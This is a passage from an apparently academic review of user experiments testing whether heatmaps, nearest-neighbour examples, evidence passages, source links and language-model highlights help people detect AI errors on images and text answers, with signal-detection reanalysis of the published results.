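If people behave the same with real and faulty highlights, they may have ignored both, or they may have tried to use the real ones and failed. The real highlights may also have been no more accurate than the faulty ones, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

The last possibility affects a recent placebo experiment on written explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. They were right 47.9% of the time with an explanation written for that case, 45.8% with one written for a different case, and 45.0% with none. Participants were significantly more confident with the real explanations than with none. The mismatched explanations raised confidence by a similar amount, though that result just missed statistical significance. But the interval for the effect of real explanations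 on accuracy is wide, corresponding to anything from about 36 to 65% correct, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large benefit.

A group with perfect highlights can help separate the other possibilities. Baer and colleagues' participants did best when the highlights were fully correct, so at least some people could use accurate highlights on that task. If real highlights had failed to help on the same curves, inaccuracy would have been the likely cause. In contrast, Im and colleagues' oracle maps did not significantly improve people's predictions, even though they were designed to reveal most of the answers. On a task like that, better attribution methods would probably not help much until people had learned how to read the maps.

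## Experiments on spotting an image classifier's mistakes

People who use an image classifier can usually see its output, so they need to decide whether to believe it rather than guess what it is. In most error-detection experiments with images, participants see a photograph with the classifier's label and either accept or reject the label.

Two rates describe the answers. The hit rate $H$ is the share of right labels that people accept, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong labels that they accept. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the test images, then

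$$\text{accuracy} = a\,H + (1-a)(1-F)$$

As in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, accuracy can change just because people become more willing to accept labels. If highlights raise both $H$ and $F$ by 10 points, accuracy rises by 5 points when the classifier is right on three quarters of the images, and falls by about 3 points when it is right on one third. Experimenters therefore need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong labels.

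Balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on right labels and on wrong labels, stays the same in this example. Signal detection theory separates the two effects more carefully. It assumes that each label gives a person some amount of evidence that it is right, and that the person accepts it when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

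$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero if people accept wrong labels as often as right ones. The criterion $c$ is negative if they lean towards accepting. Someone who accepts 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 1.68 and a $c$ of zero. Someone who accepts 95% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones has almost the same $d'$, 1.64, but a much lower $c$.

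In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants had similar overall accuracy with different kinds of decision support, but designs that recommended an answer led them to act on less evidence. Domain experts were also affected.

Accepting a label also doesn't necessarily mean relying on the classifier, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates both rates only for cases where a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. The accept-or-reject protocol can't separate reliance from independent agreement, because participants see the label from the start.

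### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen and colleagues ran the protocol with 320 lay people. Half of them judged labels from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other half judged only dog breeds. Everyone, including the group without an explanation, saw the classifier's confidence beside the label. Before each question, they also read a short definition of the label and saw three clear examples of it.

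One group saw attribution maps from Grad-CAM, and another saw maps from Extremal Perturbation. Another saw a placebo heatmap from PoolNet, a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object in a picture. The last group saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, the training images with the predicted label that were most similar to it in the classifier's internal features.

Each participant answered 30 scored questions. On average, the classifier had labeled a third of the images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

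| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, but participants did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the PoolNet heatmap. The published standard deviations imply that Grad-CAM's effect on ImageNet accuracy, compared with confidence scores alone, is between about −4 and +4 percentage points.

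On dog breeds, people with Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people with confidence scores alone. The evidence for this is weaker than the significant result suggests, because a rough 95% interval for the effect of Extremal Perturbation runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of less than one point. None of the groups did well, since a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

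The next table shows separately how well people told right labels from wrong ones ($d'$) and how willing they were to accept a label ($c$). It covers only the unaltered photographs, half of which had right labels. Both measures were calculated from the group averages that Nguyen and colleagues published.

| | ImageNet: right and wrong labels accepted | $d'$ | $c$ | Dogs: right and wrong labels accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
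|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6%, 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 | 75.1%, 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1%, 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 | 77.9%, 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7%, 39.7% | 1.37 | −0.42 | 79.0%, 67.5% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| PoolNet heatmap | 83.8%, 39.6% | 1.25 | −0.36 | 71.2%, 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3%, 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 | 79.6%, 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

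None of the explanations changed sensitivity ($d'$) by more than about 0.3, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance because each group judged roughly 300 right and 300 wrong labels. On dogs, the clearest change was in the criterion. People shown Extremal Perturbation maps or nearest neighbours accepted about 4 percentage points more of the right labels and 9 points more of the wrong ones.

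Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest why. When the classifier confused two breeds, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's whole face, which looks like a sensible reason for either label. The PoolNet heatmap covered the whole body or something irrelevant. People who saw it rejected more labels, so they were the best group at rejecting wrong dog labels but the worst at accepting right ones.

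The same caution applies to the adversarial dogs, where people shown only confidence scores did best. Every label on those images is wrong, so accuracy is the share of labels people rejected. A high score could mean that people noticed the mistakes or that they distrusted labels in general.

### From the test set to ordinary photographs

Real users would see far fewer mistakes than these participants did. To estimate how people would do on ordinary images, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the unaltered photographs into six bins, by whether the classifier's label was right and whether its confidence was low, medium or high. They measured participants' accuracy in each bin, then weighted the bins by how common such images are. For comparison, they scored the "AI alone" by accepting a label if the confidence reached a threshold, 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs.

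On ImageNet, the rule was correct 80.79% of the time, people with confidence scores 84.79%, and people with Grad-CAM maps 88.77%. On dogs, the rule was correct 81.14% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with confidence scores alone or with any heatmap (the paper quotes 76.45%). Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference by prior knowledge, since most people can recognise a ladle or a pair of jeans but few know 120 breeds of dog.

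On dogs, nearest neighbours ranked near the bottom in the test set, where most labels were wrong, and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. They appeared to be the best method on ordinary photographs, where most labels are right, with an estimated accuracy of 82.88%. Much of this reversal occurred because participants who saw nearest neighbours were more willing to accept labels.

The comparison with the AI alone is also not quite fair. The bins leave out images with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, about a fifth of the total, but the rule's score includes them. On the images in the bins, the rule would do better. It gets every "easy" image right by construction, because these are the right labels with high confidence and the wrong labels with low confidence. It gets every "hard" image wrong for the same reason. Judging from the published accuracies at neighbouring thresholds,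 it gets about 56% of the medium ones right. For ImageNet, that gives

$$0.752 \times 1 + 0.173 \times 0.56 + 0.075 \times 0 \approx 0.85$$

and the result for dogs is also about 85%. By this estimate, people with confidence scores only matched the rule on ImageNet, people with Grad-CAM maps beat it by about 4 points, and every group fell short of it on dogs, including the one with nearest neighbours.

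Nguyen and colleagues credit the heatmaps for Grad-CAM's 4-point advantage over confidence scores alone, but at least half of that gain also appeared with the PoolNet heatmap, which contains no information about the classifier. All three kinds of heatmap beat the published score for the AI alone by roughly 6 to 8 points, compared with 4 for confidence scores.

Nearly all of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from correct labels with high confidence. People who saw only confidence scores wrongly rejected about 8% of these labels, while people who saw Grad-CAM maps rejected about 2%. Each figure is based on roughly 100 answers, so a difference of six answers became a gain of almost 4 points on ordinary photographs. The PoolNet group rejected about 4% of these labels. Any picture that draws attention to the main object may help people avoid careless rejections, whether or not it describes the classifier.

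Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps scored 68.00%, and the six who saw nearest neighbours scored 76.67%. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, and no experts worked without an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped them. Lay people scored 72.58% with Grad-CAM maps, so there is no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its maps more useful.

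### Judging a prediction by its explanation

A participant who sees the label can often ignore the highlights and look only at the photograph. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *HIVE* by hiding the names of the predicted classes. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, using photographs from ImageNet and from a collection covering 200 bird species.

Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three models with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so its heatmap is part of how it computes its output. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with "prototypes", patches from training images that the model learned to treat as typical of a class.

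In the *agreement* task, participants saw an explanation of one prediction and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they judged 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones to be correct. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ |
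|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 50.8% | 0.04 |

People could tell almost nothing from a Grad-CAM map of a bird about whether the prediction was right. However, calculating $d'$ from group averages usually makes people look less sensitive than they are if they differ in how readily they accept predictions. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it is also close to chance (50%). If the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions varied independently between people, its 95% interval would be about 48 to 57%.

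In the *distinction* task, participants saw four possible classes for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations for bird photographs, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong.

The 71.2% doesn't mean that participants could detect errors. Kim and colleagues also asked which class the model had predicted. Participants identified it 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong, so Grad-CAM's maps apparently gave some indication of the model's choice. When the model was right, the map for its predicted class was also the map for the correct class, so anyone who picked the most convincing map scored well on both questions. When the model was wrong, the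 same strategy led them to the wrong class.

Results on ImageNet were similar but weaker, at 51.2% for right predictions and 30.0% for wrong ones. Telling participants what was in the photograph didn't help, perhaps because it encouraged them to choose the map that best outlined the object.

Hiding the labels keeps participants from using prior knowledge, but a mask may need the label to be useful. For example, highlighted snow is a reason to reject the label "wolf" only if the participant can see that label. HIVE therefore tests whether the masks for right and wrong predictions look different in themselves, and a mask that failed this test could still help someone who knew the label.

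*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how HIVE treats the prototype models. HIVE groups the prototypes by class and hides the numbers the models compute for them, so participants do not follow how those models reach an output. This may have put ProtoPNet and ProtoTree at a disadvantage.

### Whether highlights create trust

Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues accepted most wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones, but their study had no group without explanations for comparison. It compared each acceptance rate with 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

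The researchers left out a group that saw no explanations because, with the labels hidden, its members would have had no relevant information. That is a good reason in the distinction task, where people without information would score 25%, but a poor one in the agreement task, where they would not necessarily say "correct" half the time. They might assume that software is usually right and accept, for example, two thirds of its predictions. A placebo map would have shown how much of the acceptance was due to the explanations' content.

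Nguyen and colleagues' experiment does include a comparison without heatmaps. With confidence scores alone, people accepted 66.7% of the labels on unaltered dog photographs, although half of those labels were wrong. Acceptance was 69.1% with Grad-CAM, 73.3% with Extremal Perturbation and 62.7% with the PoolNet heatmap. On ImageNet, no heatmap changed acceptance by more than 2 percentage points. With this many answers, differences of about 5 points could arise by chance, and only the 6.6-point increase with Extremal Perturbation on dog photographs is larger than that.

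The two experiments differ in too many ways for their acceptance rates to be compared directly. But people in Nguyen and colleagues' study accepted most wrong dog labels even when they saw no attribution map, and Grad-CAM maps added little to that acceptance. Much of the acceptance in HIVE may likewise have had nothing to do with the explanations.

HIVE has better evidence that people like having explanations. On average, participants said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with them before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. Those are large margins given how little Grad-CAM helped participants recognise a model's mistakes on birds.

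### Reasons to doubt

In a task with higher imagined stakes, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*) had 501 participants decide, with an AI's help, which mushrooms to pick. Separate groups saw Grad-CAM maps, nearest-neighbour examples, or concepts from network dissection, a method that describes parts of a network by the visual features they respond to.

Nearest neighbours improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than people expect. An earlier paper on a mushroom experiment, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2022), reached a more positive conclusion. In that experiment,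 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival played a picking game in an artificial forest.

The finding about reasons to doubt is useful but partly circular, because a user can't know in advance which explanations will point the right way. A method needs to give reasons for doubt more often when the classifier is wrong than when it is right. Otherwise, it only makes people more suspicious in general. General suspicion could still be worthwhile for mushrooms, since accepting a poisonous one may be fatal and throwing away an edible one does little harm, but a warning printed on every label would have the same effect.

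Nearest neighbours can give people a reason to reject a wrong label. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The method fails when the correct and predicted classes look alike. For an Eskimo dog labelled "malamute", the neighbours were malamutes that most people could not tell apart from the Eskimo dog.

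Researchers have since tried to make the comparison more specific. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) drew boxes around matching parts of the photograph and its neighbours. On birds, people who saw these boxes made more accurate decisions than people who saw ordinary neighbours or no explanation, because the boxes helped them reject wrong labels. But they were also the least accurate of all the groups when the label was right, so part of the benefit was probably that they rejected labels more readily. *PCNN* (2023) instead shows neighbours from several likely classes, so that people can compare the predicted species with the other likely ones.

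### When location is the missing information

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is the most thorough review of this literature. It covers 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications, found by a search in February 2024. Of the 68 studies, 47 had a baseline without maps. Maps helped participants in 26 of those 47 studies, hindered them in 14 and had no effect in 33. These counts add up to more than 47 because many studies reported several results and were counted more than once.

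Müller warns against reading much into these counts. A study that found an overall benefit but worse performance in one condition counts equally as a benefit and as a harm. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, and the review did not exclude small or badly designed studies. Many of the null results may therefore have missed real effects, and some of the benefits may be due to chance.

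The results are more informative when split by task. Maps tended to help with tasks about the classifier, such as finding a bias, mostly when the classifier was wrong. They rarely helped with tasks about the image, such as deciding what it showed, and then only when the classifier was right. Accept-or-reject experiments fall between the two. Müller placed Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with the tasks about images and a similar one with the tasks about classifiers, and admitted that the difference between the two kinds of task is small. Müller also counted HIVE among the studies in which maps increased agreement with the AI, although HIVE could not measure an increase.

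Müller argues that a map shows people where to look, so it helps when they don't already know. Someone judging whether a photograph shows a ladle can already see the object. Someone estimating a person's age from a face, as in Chu and colleagues' experiment, knows where the wrinkles are but not how many years they add. But people searching for a small target in a cluttered image often benefit from a correct marker. Misplaced markers harm performance on such tasks. In a simulated quality-control experiment that Müller describes, people who saw them did worse than people who saw no highlights.

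A large benefit in a factory fits this account. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. The median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with the same kind of AI support without them. Defects are small and appear in unpredictable places, but workers can recognise them once a heatmap points to them. The ratio doesn't show how much accuracy improved, since a fall in the error rate from 10% to 2% and a fall from 1% to 0.2% are both five-fold. Still, this preregistered experiment with the intended users is strong evidence that heatmaps can help people decide when to overrule an AI.

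In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a model answers questions about scanned documents and highlights the part of the page it used for each answer. With these highlights, participants reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones, and they could often work out the right answer from the explanations alone. Readers can check an answer directly against the highlighted text, which they can't do with a heatmap over a dog's face.

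Other recent studies test explanations that name the features a model detected instead of marking the parts of the image it used. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether such an explanation suggested that the AI had used the background of a scene. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested cases where the named features were wrong but the label was right. In one version of the interface, the number of wrong features barely affected how accurately people classified the image, but no image had more than two, so the study could not have detected much of an effect. Naming features may provide information that a mask leaves out, but people still have to treat a suspicious feature as a reason to reject the label.

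Any explanation also has to improve on the confidence score, which the classifier already provides and which takes no skill to read. Müller found that adding maps to confidence scores helped in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally did harm. In one of these experiments, by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more with the AI when it was unsure and less when it was confident. Researchers have barely examined whether the maps contain information about errors that the confidence score lacks. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported no known earlier study comparing the two as ways of flagging individual errors when a classifier moves to a different hospital.

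## Experiments on spotting mistakes in text answers

Highlights in a text may mark the words that influenced a classifier's output, as when LIME picks out "bittersweet" in a film review. They may instead mark a passage that is supposed to support an answer, such as the sentence in an encyclopedia article that names Einstein's birthplace. A reader can check the answer against a supporting passage. If the article is reliable and the sentence names the same town as the answer, the answer is right, however the model found it. A reader can't check an output this way using highlights on influential words, because a word can strongly influence a classifier even when the output is wrong.

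### Marking the words a classifier used

In many earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, the model was much more accurate than people, so anything that made them agree with it more raised their scores. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which their classifier was 84% accurate, about as accurate as the crowd workers who took part. Workers decided whether each review was mostly positive or negative, and learned after each one whether they had been right. An extra bonus started at 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn it just by following the classifier.

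On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the classifier's label and confidence. Their accuracy was 88% when they also saw LIME highlights for the predicted label. The estimated effect of the highlights is unusually precise because each group had about 100 people and their scores varied little. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −2.4 to +0.6 percentage points, so any benefit was negligible, at least on these 50 reviews.

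The average combines two opposite effects of highlights, which made workers more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, workers with highlights were 5 percentage points more accurate than those with confidence alone when the classifier was wrong. It was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, so the difference is less than half a review per person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who therefore learned to discount its advice.

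In one condition, a researcher picked convincing phrases by hand to replace the ones LIME had chosen. More workers called these explanations useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews), but their decisions were no more accurate. In both conditions in this comparison, the interface also highlighted evidence for the opposite label whenever the classifier's confidence was below about 89%. Workers then agreed with the classifier less often on uncertain reviews, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A third task used logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, with short written arguments instead of highlights. The arguments did not improve on confidence scores either, and showing arguments only for the AI's answer made people worse at rejecting its mistakes.

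Some workers said they used the highlights to read faster, which may explain part of the harm. If a review opens with praise but ends in disappointment, someone who stops reading at the highlighted praise will miss the negative verdict and agree that the review is positive.

### Supplying the evidence for an answer

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations that gave people new information, unlike highlights on a review, which repeat words the reader already has. The system answered factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and each of 525 crowd workers accepted or rejected 40 of its answers, half of which were wrong. Five of the seven groups heard the answers, because many people ask voice assistants such questions, and the other two read them on a screen.

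Workers who heard only the answer correctly judged whether it was right 57.2% of the time. Those who also heard the system's confidence scored 68.1%. Another group also heard the Wikipedia sentence that the answer came from, and scored 75.6%. This group accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for confidence alone. Judging by the overall scores, it also accepted about 85% of the right answers, compared with about 76%. The sentence therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more or less willing to accept answers.

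Hearing the whole passage took 30 to 40 seconds and was not significantly better than hearing the confidence score. Participants who read the whole passage on a screen did best, with 77.6% accuracy, and accepted only 30% of wrong answers. But no group read the confidence score without evidence, so the advantage of the on-screen passage over spoken confidence partly reflects the difference between reading and listening. The comparison between the spoken sentence and spoken confidence avoids this problem.

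The choice of questions probably made the evidence passages look more helpful than they are. González and colleagues removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with a passage that didn't justify the answer. In ordinary use, such passages would lead careful readers to reject correct answers.

An earlier study, *QED* (2020), had people judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers using highlights that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. People had written these explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model. According to González and colleagues, the explanations improved accuracy only marginally, and the study did not compare them with confidence scores.

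### Marking a passage that people can already read

In the experiment by González and colleagues, workers saw Wikipedia text only if the system supplied it, so the experiment does not show whether highlighting helps people who already have the passage. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave every participant the source text and varied the markings on it.

Forty people answered questions about short texts. For each answer, they either highlighted the words that supported it or explained it in writing. Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four of which were wrong. They believed that everything came from an AI. Some saw the human highlights. Others saw the 15 words that had influenced BERT most, according to either Integrated Gradients or conservative LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to language models. Other groups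 saw only the answer highlighted or no highlights.

People rated the human highlights as clearly more helpful than either machine method, with a gap of 1.2 points out of 5 over Integrated Gradients. But they judged only about 72% of the answers correctly with the human highlights, and about the same with two of the other displays, compared with 80.8% with Integrated Gradients and 79.2% with no highlights. On a separate set of questions, they were right 67.5% of the time with explanations written by ChatGPT and 72.5% with no explanation. None of these differences in accuracy was significant, but with about 15 people per group, only a very large difference would have been.

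Pafla and colleagues argue that good explanations pose a dilemma because they help when the answer is right but make a wrong answer more convincing. Their main evidence is that people judged fewer answers correctly if they found the explanations more helpful (a correlation of −0.26) or trusted the AI more (−0.38).

A simpler explanation for the correlation with trust is that catching mistakes may have lowered people's trust, rather than trust preventing them from catching mistakes. Across the whole experiment, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so their scores differed almost entirely because of the wrong answers. They rated their trust at the end, when anyone who had caught several mistakes had good reason to trust the AI less. The comparison between human and machine highlights is also flawed, because the human highlights came with answers that people had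 given, which included different mistakes from BERT's. The dilemma is plausible, but a better test would keep the wrong answers the same and change only how persuasive the highlights are.

### Highlights that a language model writes itself

*HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought, 2025) comes closer to such a test. The method prompts a language model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then tag the same facts wherever its reasoning uses them. The user sees the tagged words as highlights. These highlights don't come from an attribution method and may not mark what the model actually relied on.

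In the experiment, 63 students checked answers to arithmetic problems and reading questions. Several language models produced the 120 answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers with the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
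| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Students worked about a quarter faster with highlights but accepted far more of the wrong answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published standard deviations suggest that this increase was between 4 and 30 percentage points. The gain on right answers is small enough to be due to chance.

A scoring rule may have produced some of the 17-point gap, though probably not all of it. Students had two minutes per answer, and the researchers recorded a time-out as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Those extra time-outs would have raised their scores on wrong answers and lowered their scores on right ones, which is the same pattern as in the table.

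*HoT* argues that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice because language models are usually right, and it estimates an average gain of 3.3 points across 17 collections of questions. Based on the rates in the table, highlights would raise accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But accuracy is a poor measure of checking when mistakes are rare. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, students would judge about 82 answers correctly with highlights and about 78 without them, while someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 correctly. The purpose of checking is to catch the ten mistakes, and students would catch between five and six of them with highlights and about seven without.

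### Sources that people have to open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and written explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers after seeing a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. The model's answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three links, or with both.

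| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but the reduction was much smaller when an explanation accompanied the links.

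The links helped even though people opened them only 22 to 28% of the time. People who did not click could learn nothing from the source itself, but the presence of links could still affect how credible the answer seemed. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) isolated that effect by including some random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants asked their own questions and received answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised self-reported trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked them, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

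An explanation can also expose a mistake by contradicting itself. One of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained such an inconsistency. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one, so people can't count on finding an inconsistency when a model is wrong.

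### Does the explanation let a person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that results on explanations are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Fok and Weld's model case is a maze that an AI predicts has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, accept it if it is unbroken, and solve only the mazes where the path fails. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is usually worse than the person. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance. This benefit depends on checking being much easier than solving, as it is for many hard problems in computer science.

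Sentiment highlights do not offer this kind of shortcut. A review can contain the highlighted praise and still be negative, so a person can verify the label only by reading the rest, which they could have done without highlights. A faulty explanation can sometimes reveal that the AI is wrong, but Fok and Weld think this is rare, since models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer, in which case the person may reject the answer, or at best has to solve the problem from scratch.

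To support the argument, they sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI achieved complementary performance. In the other 24, explanations did not clearly help people and AI achieve it. Three of these did show complementary performance, including Bansal and colleagues' two tasks, but people achieved it with confidence scores alone.

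This division is probably too neat. Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known, and others might have classified them differently. They also count González and colleagues' experiment as a success. But that experiment had no group that answered the questions unaided, and rejecting a wrong answer does not give people the right one. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how easily people could verify answers with each explanation before the experiment was run.

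The acceptance rates are another test of the argument. People should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones if an explanation helps them verify answers, but more of both if it only persuades them.

| What people gained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence from Wikipedia (González and colleagues) | 76% → 85% | 40% → 34% |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
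| Written explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Highlights in the model's reasoning (*HoT*) | 79% → 84% | 28% → 45% |

The results fit the argument well. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they were given outside evidence, but more inclined to accept every answer when they were given only the model's own account or highlights on text they already had. The table also suggests, more narrowly, that the evidence helped and the highlighting mostly did not. The evidence González and colleagues supplied was a passage. Of these experiments, only *QED* found that people were more accurate with a marked passage than with an unmarked one, and that gain was marginal. Marking may matter more in long documents. Pafla and colleagues' texts had at most 175 words, so people could easily read them in full.

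Evidence that people can check may still mislead them. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, González and colleagues' system answered "30". It quoted a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League combined, with 15 in each. Many people saw "30 teams" and "National League" and accepted the answer, even though the sentence showed it was wrong. Such overlapping words accounted for about a third of people's errors. Most of the other errors involved passages that sounded relevant but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that says only that he was a Portuguese friar.

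Readers in these cases could have verified the answer and did not. Some of the mistakes that *HoT*'s students missed were harder to catch because the highlights covered only part of what needed checking. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two, overlooked a third later in the passage, and answered "two". Both highlights were accurate, but highlights cannot show what the model left out, and a count is wrong if anything is missing. Fok and Weld describe the same difficulty with a maze. Drawing the path to one of three exits does little to prove that it is the closest, while drawing the shortest path to all three would settle the question. In an arithmetic problem, the model used the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlighting the numbers does not help readers verify the multiplication.

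Whether an explanation helps people verify an answer therefore depends on the question as much as on the explanation. A reader can confirm where someone was born from a single highlighted sentence, but not how often something happened or whether a calculation is correct. The effort of checking also matters, as the unopened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggest.

Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has to judge a single answer. A sentence that proves the answer is just as useful if the system found it only after producing the answer. They limit this claim to isolated decisions. Someone who wants to know whether a model will also be right about other questions, or whether it has learned to rely on the wrong thing, needs an explanation that accurately describes the model.

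## Experiments with clinicians reading medical images

A radiologist can use a heatmap as a pointer to a possible lesion. If it marks a rib on an X-ray, the radiologist can look at the rib and decide whether it is broken, whatever made the model highlight it, much as a reader can check a highlighted sentence. For this use, the heatmap only has to mark something worth looking at. A clinician can also treat the heatmap as an explanation of the model's output, and distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia because the heatmap marks the patient's shoulder. This requires a heatmap that faithfully shows what the model relied on, and a clinician who notices when the model's reasoning is bad.

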